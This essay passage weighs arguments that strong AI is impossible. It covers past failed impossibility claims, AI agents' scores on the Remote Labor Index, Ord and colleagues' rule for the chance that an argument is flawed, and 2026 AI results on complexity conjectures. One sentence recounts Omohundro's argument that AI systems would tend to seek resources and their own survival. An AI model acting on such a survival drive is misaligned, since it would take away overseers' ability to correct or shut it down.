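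Newcomb's best-known statement appears in his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He wrote that "no possible combination of known substances, known forms of machinery" and known forces could make a practical machine for flying long distances, and that this had been demonstrated as completely as any physical fact could be. By then the Wrights had flown 24 miles without landing.

Newcomb based his main argument on a geometric fact. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. He concluded that the first successful machine would be built by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect.

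But lift also grows with the square of the speed, so the doubled machine can support itself by flying about 41% faster. Newcomb explained in the same chapter that a tilted plane can support any weight if it moves fast enough. He objected that such a machine could never stop, because "Once he stops he falls a dead mass". Pilots solved this by landing while still moving.

Newcomb also admitted that the geometry applies only when comparing two machines of the same design. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that an engineer could change the design instead of enlarging it, and Newcomb agreed. His argument, like von Neumann's proof about hidden variables, was sound for the cases it covered, but those cases didn't include the design that succeeded. Newcomb had wanted a metal sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick that was as stiff as a board. The Wrights stretched cloth over wooden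 frames and got the stiffness from struts and wires between two wings.

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed atomic energy in a speech in Leicester on 11 September 1933. The Times reported him the next day as saying that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was "talking moonshine". He was describing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. A hit could release more energy than the proton carried, but most protons missed, so the experiments used more energy than they released.

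Rutherford's claim was correct for protons, which atomic nuclei repel. Nuclei do not repel neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the claim in London and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each neutron that splits a nucleus releases more neutrons. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons split uranium, and on 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor.

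### Dreyfus, Bender and Koller

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus for the RAND Corporation, reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten a chess program in 1960. People often misreport this as a prediction that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from MIT, beat Dreyfus himself.

He thought good players notice promising areas of the board without running through the possibilities, and he doubted that digital computers could do the same. He argued that a program that had to go through the possibilities one by one would face too many as it looked further ahead.

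In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion by examining about 200 million positions a second. Twenty years later AlphaZero played even better while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second as the leading conventional program, because it had learned which moves looked promising. Dreyfus was right that recognizing promising moves matters, but he was wrong to doubt that a digital computer could acquire a skill like it.

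In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a language model trained only on text has no way to learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually impersonates one of them, successfully making small talk. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks what to do when she has only some sticks. Bender and Koller said the octopus would fail to help because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

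Bender and Koller also tried the bear message on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, along with the unfinished sentence "Three plus five equals". It handled both badly. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced a few weeks before they presented their paper, answered almost every two-digit addition correctly after seeing some examples. Today's models give sensible advice about bears and solve far harder problems.

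These examples became outdated very quickly as tests of what language models could do. Bender and Koller's stricter claim is harder to assess. They allowed that a system might learn meaning if its training included something besides text, and developers now also train models on pictures, human feedback and the results of running code. The question of whether such a model understands its own advice is close to the one Searle asked about the man in the room.

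### The Remote Labor Index

Another common argument is based on jobs that current systems do badly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) made it possible to measure how long such failures last. It contains 240 freelance projects in 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each project has the client's instructions, the files the freelancer needed and the finished work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took over a hundred hours.

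An AI agent gets the instructions and files and must complete the whole job. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time.

In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, scored 2.5%. Failed submissions included empty files, childlike drawings and an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best score at 15.8% in mid-2026. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. On 240 projects, that is a rise from 6 successes to 99 in about a year.

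Better models don't account for all of it, because by mid-2026 the testers were giving agents up to 24 hours per project, more than thirty professional programs and a second agent to criticise the first one's work. The index leaves out physical work, teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client. Mazeika and colleagues say that even an agent with a perfect score might do worse than people at the jobs they excluded.

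It is also unclear how well the index predicts performance in a particular workplace. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the newer models Epoch AI tested, including Fable 5.2, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

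AI agents also master jobs in a surprising order. The Center for AI Safety found that they don't do worse on projects that take people longer. They finish some hours-long coding jobs in minutes but can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. So what machines can't do this year is a poor guide to which jobs are hardest for them in principle.

### Forecasts that were too optimistic

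AI's supporters have a bad record too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". By 1985 no machine had come close. More than forty years later, the best agent still fails at most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Simon had also forecast, in a 1958 paper with Allen Newell, that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. They were right that machines could do both, but badly wrong about how soon. The chess title took almost forty years and the theorem took longer still, though AI systems settled several famous conjectures in 2026.

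In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said it was possible to build a model of the human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project for one of its largest research programmes. The project's original goal was to simulate a whole human brain, and its planned budget was about a billion euros over a decade.

In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management. After an outside review, Markram lost control of it, and the project turned to building databases and software for other researchers. It ended in 2023 without the promised simulation. The most detailed model Markram's team had published by 2015 covered about 31,000 neurons from a young rat, roughly one for every 2.8 million in a human brain. Markram had promised the simulation before anyone had the data for it, so the project's failure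 to produce one doesn't show that it is impossible.

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published case studies of five well-known AI predictions. One was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers expected ten people to make a significant advance on machine intelligence in one summer. Another was Dreyfus's paper, which the three researchers judged largely right about the AI of its time. They also covered Searle's Chinese room and Steve Omohundro's argument that very different AI systems would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival.

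The fifth case was a set of forecasts for 2009 by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He rated 86% of his predictions as correct or essentially correct, but volunteers who checked them for Armstrong and his colleagues accepted only about half. Half is respectable for ten-year forecasts of technology, but the gap between the two ratings shows why forecasters shouldn't assess their own predictions.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that experts were generally overconfident and especially poor at predicting dates. In an earlier paper, Armstrong and Sotala had collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and the experts' dates were much like those of non-experts.

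### Why the failures are easier to remember

A list of famous mistakes can't show how often experts are wrong. Suppose scientists have called 1,000 things impossible and were wrong about 50 of them, an error rate of 5%. If later writers retell all 50 mistakes but only 10 of the 950 correct claims, the experts will be wrong in 50 of the 60 retold cases, or 83%.

Newcomb was right about some schemes he dismissed, though hardly anyone quotes him on them. In 1901 he ridiculed a scheme, paid for by Congress, to make rain in Texas by setting off dynamite in the sky. The explosions didn't bring reliable rain. In the 1906 book he called it futile to build a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin shell, because no known material would withstand the pressure. Nobody has flown in such a balloon. The popular lists also leave out the Paris Academy's long record of rejecting papers on squaring the circle.

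The way people phrase such claims adds to the imbalance. "Machines will do all human work by 1985" failed once 1985 had passed. "Machines will never do all human work" has no deadline, so a single success can refute it but no number of years can confirm it. The claims of impossibility that get settled are therefore mostly the ones that fail.

The historical cases give good reason to distrust an argument that something is impossible when it rests only on not seeing how it could be done. Newcomb and Rutherford were leading scientists who understood the obstacles to the methods they had in mind, but both underestimated how different the successful method could be. These cases don't show what fraction of such arguments fail, because estimating that would require a list that also included the correct ones.

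The failure of earlier impossibility claims doesn't show that strong AI is possible either. *Historical Perspective* retells Newcomb's mistake about flight on a website named after a wheel that Johann Bessler exhibited in the 1710s as a perpetual-motion machine. If Newcomb's mistake were evidence for strong AI, it would be equally good evidence that the wheel worked. Newcomb himself wrote in 1901 that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is not a sound inference about something people have long sought and never found.

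## How much weight does each kind of argument deserve?

When deciding how far to believe a new proof that machines can never match people, it helps to ask how likely the argument is to be wrong, and what you would expect if it were. The author's confidence isn't much help, since Newcomb was just as confident about aircraft.

### The chance that an argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a rule. They were writing about experts who put the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X be the event, and let A mean that the expert's argument is sound. Then

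P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. The expert's report supplies only P(X|A).

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ mentioned by a particle physicist. With 10⁻⁴⁰ in place of one in a billion, the total is still one in a million.

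If an argument concludes that X is impossible, P(X|A) is zero and only the second term is left. Here are some illustrative numbers for relativity's ban on faster-than-light signals and for a newly published proof that strong AI is impossible:

| X | Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of X if it is flawed | Chance of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sends a signal faster than light | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
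| Strong AI is possible | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

The number in the first row is tiny because relativity has passed very precise tests, and even if it fails somewhere, most failures wouldn't let anyone build a transmitter. In the second row, 0.8 is roughly the probability the reader assigned before seeing the proof. Someone who started at 0.1 would end at 0.03. Either way, the proof cuts the probability to 30% of its earlier value, which is a large reduction but far from ruling the possibility out.

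A 30% chance of a flaw may not be too harsh. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if readers examined them all as closely as those in the top journals. The share of papers with flaws is higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Impossibility claims about AI are probably flawed more often than papers in general. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark seven of the 44 results in their table as unproved and five more as lacking a rigorous proof.

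A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 30% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 9%, which would bring 0.24 down to 0.07. Physicists took this approach when assessing whether the Large Hadron Collider could make a dangerous black hole. They argued that such a hole would evaporate. If it didn't, it should keep the electric charge it picked up, and charged holes made by cosmic rays would already have been stopping inside the Earth. If it was both stable and neutral, any hole able to swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers a case where the previous one fails. Lucas's and Penrose's arguments don't support each other in this way, because both require a person to know that a system of reasoning is sound, and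 a flaw in that step would undermine both.

Ord and colleagues also separate the places where a mistake can occur:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

The model describes the particular case to which somebody applies the theory. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release between 4 and 8 megatons. It released 15. Their nuclear theory was sound, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, an ingredient that turned out to supply much of the energy.

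### Proofs that a computer has checked

Even tiny error rates add up in a long argument. If each of thirty steps has one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, the argument has a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, has attracted many long arguments. It is the claim that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on a single line, and it determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Maier (2026) writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim a proof every year and that almost all of these proofs are wrong. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one that he had found with the company's Claude models. It was 17 million lines long, so one error in every 10,000 lines would have meant 1,700 errors.

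The proof contained no errors, because Alpöge wrote it for the proof checker Lean, which accepted every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own check and found no errors either. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, mentions a 940-page proof by a human author that appeared the same day. Readers using AI models reported problems in that proof within hours.

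Lean can bring the chance of a calculation error close to zero, but it can't check whether a model fits the world. The Riemann hypothesis is pure mathematics and needs no such model. An argument about what machines can do always needs one. Take van Rooij and colleagues' claim that nobody can build a human-like machine by learning from data. Suppose you are 96% sure that hard problems have no fast solutions, 99% sure that the proof contains no slips, and 10% sure that human behaviour is among the patterns too hard to learn. Then

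P(A) = 0.96 × 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.095.

If somebody checked the proof in Lean, this would rise to 0.096.

### What makes a conjecture credible?

Mathematicians have good reasons to believe the Riemann hypothesis, although no one has proved it. By 2021 computers had checked more than 12 trillion zeros of the zeta function, and all of them were on the critical line, as the hypothesis requires. Pierre Deligne also proved an analogue of the hypothesis in 1974.

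The trillions of zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. In 1897 Franz Mertens made a conjecture about a running total over the whole numbers. A number with a repeated prime factor, such as 12, counts as 0. Any other number counts as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. He conjectured that for any x above 1, the total after x numbers is between −√x and √x. Computers have found no exception among the first 10¹⁶ numbers. Yet Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that an exception exists, probably so far out that no computer will ever reach it. A search supports a conjecture only to the extent that it would have found an exception if one existed.

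Exceptions to conjectured limits on computing are harder to search for, because an exception would be a new method and people can try only the methods they think of. The most famous of these conjectures, P ≠ NP, is that some problems have answers a computer can check quickly but can't find quickly. It was still open in late November 2026, according to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026).

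In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch gave his reasons for believing P ≠ NP. One is that many people have looked for a fast method for an NP-hard problem and failed. He finds the links between these problems more persuasive, since a fast method for one would lead to fast methods for thousands of others. The links also make the failed attempts stronger evidence, because people in scheduling, chip design, biology and many other fields have looked for fast methods for their own problems, and any one of them could have refuted the conjecture by accident.

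A related result adds a little support. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the P ≠ NP conjecture. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, the two still differ only in their minus signs. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but the proofs show that for permanents the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Aaronson said this raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. It had been 97% until October, when a stronger conjecture about the same problems turned out to be false.

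### Supposed limits that fell in 2026

Gasarch wrote his list two years before he published it, and it included two other conjectures that he believed. One concerned the 3SUM problem, which is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The known methods took about n² steps, and most experts thought no method could lower the exponent. The other conjecture was that no method could lower the exponent in n³ for finding the shortest routes between every pair of points in a network. His evidence was again that many people had tried and failed, but each problem had only 15 to 20 equivalents, and he regretted that no theorem tied them to thousands of others, as with P ≠ NP.

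*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) disproved both conjectures by solving 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and APSP in about n^2.9995. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method saves about 1% on a list of a million numbers, and the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for it to be twice as fast as the old one. The result shows that n² was wrong as an exact limit for 3SUM, but it hardly affects anyone who used n² to plan a real computation.

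The conjecture that had shaken Aaronson's confidence was the exponential-time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns satisfiability puzzles with n variables, three of them in each condition. It says that every method for solving these takes at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. Apart from constants, the exponent in the new method is

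n × (log log n) / √(log n)

which eventually falls below cn for every c. But it falls very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it reaches half of n only when the puzzle has 2²⁵⁶ variables, roughly 10⁷⁷.

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) cautions against concluding too much from this. Researchers had derived many other limits from the hypothesis, and those may still be true for other reasons. The new method also doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem.

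The earlier search for such a method can't have been very good. Within a month, other people had found much simpler refutations that experts had missed for 27 years. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes one of them.

Experts also could not tell in advance which conjectures would fail. Fortnow (2016), in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, listed several that he thought unlikely to be disproved soon, though nobody could be completely confident of them. One was a stronger form of the exponential-time hypothesis, which is now known to be false too. Another was the unique games conjecture, about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain puzzles. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reports that OpenAI has proved it. Pak (2020), in *What if they are all wrong?*, had remarked that all conjectures look equally vulnerable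 to an outsider, though they differ widely, but these looked much alike even to Fortnow, an insider.

The supposed limit on multiplication dated back even further, to 1971, when Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least about n log n steps. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that takes about that many, and most experts thought nobody would beat it. Many also believed that n log n was the limit for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reported that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated methods that take slightly fewer steps for both problems. In November, according to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, OpenAI proved that the true limit for the Fourier transform is about n√(log n), at least for circuits that only add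 numbers and multiply them by constants. For a million numbers, that is about 4.5 times fewer steps than n log n, again ignoring constant factors.

Jacques Morgenstern partly supported the old limit for the Fourier transform in 1973, when he proved that n log n is the limit for circuits that never multiply by a constant above some fixed size. His theorem still holds, so OpenAI's circuits must multiply by larger and larger constants as n grows. Researchers who took n log n as the limit for every circuit had dropped Morgenstern's condition without a proof that it didn't matter.

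### Limits that nobody expected

Conjectures that something can always be done can fail too. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that on a solid with n flat faces and d dimensions, you can get from any corner to any other along at most n − d edges. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, and three edges are enough. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a counterexample that needed slightly more. Researchers then asked whether the number of edges needed always stays within some fixed polynomial in n and d. Huiberts recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that they disagreed about the answer.

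Kalai ran an open online collaboration on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010 and another on the sunflower conjecture in 2015, and neither settled its problem. The first conjecture says that the shortest path along the edges between any two corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, is bounded by a polynomial in its dimension and number of sides. The second is about how many sets of a given size you can collect before some of them must overlap in a regular pattern. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI resolved both on 24 November 2026, disproving the first and proving the second. The failure of both collaborations had therefore given no clue which conjecture was true.

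The Hirsch result limits one popular way of solving planning problems, in which a program moves along the edges of such a solid towards the best corner. On some solids, this path is now known to be extremely long. But OpenAI also released a fast general method for these problems on the same day. Since it is fast even on those solids, it must do something other than follow the edges.

The biggest surprise came in matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. Researchers had lowered the exponent to 2.3712 by August 2026, and many expected it to reach 2 eventually. OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) discusses whether a "pretty" number is a sign that a result can't be improved. It's a weak sign, as the travelling salesman problem shows. For more than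 forty years, the best fast method for one version of the problem guaranteed a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Some people thought 1.5 was optimal, but a team lowered it by 10⁻³⁶ in 2020.

In November OpenAI proved that the exponent 2.25 is optimal for matrix multiplication by methods built from the four arithmetic operations. Any such method needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n×n matrices. Gasarch admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had never considered that somebody might prove this. Nobody has ruled out faster methods that work directly on the binary digits.

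These results justify only modest confidence in a limit supported mainly by failed attempts to beat it, and even less in its exact value. They don't justify assuming that every limit will be beaten. They matter to both sides of the argument about machines, because supporters of strong AI also rely on a conjecture, the physical Church-Turing thesis. For brains, though, well-tested physics supports that thesis.

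### What does it mean that nobody has found a prohibition?

No known theory forbids strong AI in the way that relativity forbids faster-than-light signals. How much this shows depends on how thoroughly people have looked. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a forbidding theory exists, and let q be the chance that the search would have found it. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

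p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 0.2. If the search had a 50% chance of success, finding nothing leaves

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.11.

If the search had a 90% chance of success, the remaining probability is 0.02, but if it had only a 10% chance, the remaining probability is 0.18 and we have learned almost nothing from it.

A search can fail because nobody has looked under the right conditions. A physicist in 1850 would have found no law against travelling faster than light, because nobody had tested Newton's laws near that speed. The value of q was therefore close to zero.

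It can also fail because everyone uses the same idea. If ten independent attempts each have a 20% chance of success, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. If all ten depend on a single idea that has a 20% chance of working, their combined chance is still 20%. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) gives an example from geometry, the problem of finding how many colours it takes to paint the whole plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four aren't enough by finding a set of 1,581 points that needs five. Gasarch assumed that ruling out five colours would require searching for a bigger set of points, but OpenAI ruled them out in 2026 with an entirely different approach.

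AI has made some searches much more powerful, but a single failed attempt still means little. OpenAI's October release settled 372 open problems, which Fortnow notes was under 10% of those it had tried. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis and failed, though it made progress on a related problem. A proof of the hypothesis came three months later. An AI search also needs a precise statement, and "No machine can match human general intelligence" isn't one until somebody defines its terms mathematically.

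The search for a theory that forbids strong AI has been fairly thorough in some fields. Logicians have looked for a barrier in Gödel's theorem since at least 1961, and many of them very much wanted to find one. Physicists understand the behaviour of atoms at body temperature extremely well. An undiscovered prohibition in either field would be surprising. A principle of learning that forbids strong AI is harder to rule out, because researchers have studied powerful learning machines for little more than a decade.

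Searches for a barrier to uploading or the Singularity have had less chance of success, which puts researchers in roughly the position of the physicist in 1850. Nobody has yet scanned a whole mammalian brain at the resolution of single synapses, so nobody would have seen a barrier that appears only at that stage. No experiment seems able to show whether an upload is the same person, so q is zero for experiments on that question. A limit on self-improving machines might likewise appear only once machines improve themselves without much human help.

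### Deutsch's dichotomy

Deutsch gives the absence of a prohibition far more weight. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. He reasons that if the laws allowed a transformation that nobody could ever achieve, whatever they knew, that would be a regularity in nature. Regularities have explanations, and the explanation would be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so the laws would have forbidden the transformation after all.

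One weak point is the step from a regularity to a law. The mile-wide gold sphere will probably never exist, because gold is scarce and nobody needs one. Deutsch could answer that people with enough knowledge could make the gold from other elements, as stars do. But they would still need the energy and materials, and a reason to use them for this. A shortage of matter within reach can keep something from ever happening without being a law of nature.

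Deutsch could widen "forbidden" to include whatever would need more resources than the universe can supply. His dichotomy would then be easier to defend but less useful, because showing that no known law rules out a project would no longer be enough to show that it is achievable. Somebody would also have to add up the time, energy and material it needs, which nobody can do for uploading until they know which details of the brain matter.

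The phrase "given the right knowledge" also leaves out how hard that knowledge may be to find. Anyone who knows the secret key to an encrypted file can open it in an instant. But a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a machine that tried 10¹⁸ a second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to go through them all. A program for strong AI could likewise exist in principle but be too hard to find. There may be a shortcut, though. The claim that a good cipher has no shortcut is a conjecture of the type that did badly in 2026, and people worked out how to do many difficult things, such as powered flight, without trying every possibility.

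The dichotomy concerns the true laws of nature, not just the known ones. A physicist in 1850 who applied it to the laws known then would have concluded that faster-than-light travel was achievable given the right knowledge.

The dichotomy is most useful as a challenge to critics. Anyone who says that strong AI is impossible however much people learn should explain what prevents it. If they cite a law of nature, others can test it. If they cite the resources required, others can check the calculation, and a more efficient method would change the result.

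### Who has to prove what?

Both sides often say that the burden of proof lies with the other. In 1952 Bertrand Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to see, orbits the Sun between the Earth and Mars. The fact that nobody could disprove this claim is no reason to believe it. The example applies equally to people who believe in strong AI because nobody has proved it impossible and to people who call it impossible because nobody has built it.

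Stronger claims need stronger evidence. It is easy to show that nobody knows how to upload a mind. The claim that nobody will ever upload one needs a law or a theorem to support it, because it rules out every method, including those nobody has thought of. Supporters' claims also vary in strength. The existence of brains is strong evidence that an intelligent machine is physically possible, but it is no evidence that one will arrive by 2035. Some debaters defend the modest claim when challenged and then go back to using the strong one.

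The burden of proof also depends on what people already know. The Paris Academy could reasonably reject designs for perpetual-motion machines without reading them, and a patent office can do the same today, because a working machine would overturn a law that has passed every test. A working strong AI would not overturn any such law, so critics can't dismiss a demonstration without examining it, although they can insist on a fair test.

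People who have to make decisions often can't wait for either side to prove its case. Ord and colleagues discuss the objection that their rule would prohibit everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible way for this to happen, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. That reply doesn't work for rapidly self-improving machines, because Good and others have described how machines could improve themselves this way. A government that gave this a 5% chance would have reason to prepare, whoever has the burden of proof.

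It would be fair to demand very strong evidence from a clinic offering destructive uploading that its customers survive, and unreasonable to ask customers to prove that the procedure kills. If the clinic is wrong, the customer dies, and a healthy thirty-year-old could lose fifty years of life. Someone with a week to live might accept much weaker evidence, because they would be risking only that week.
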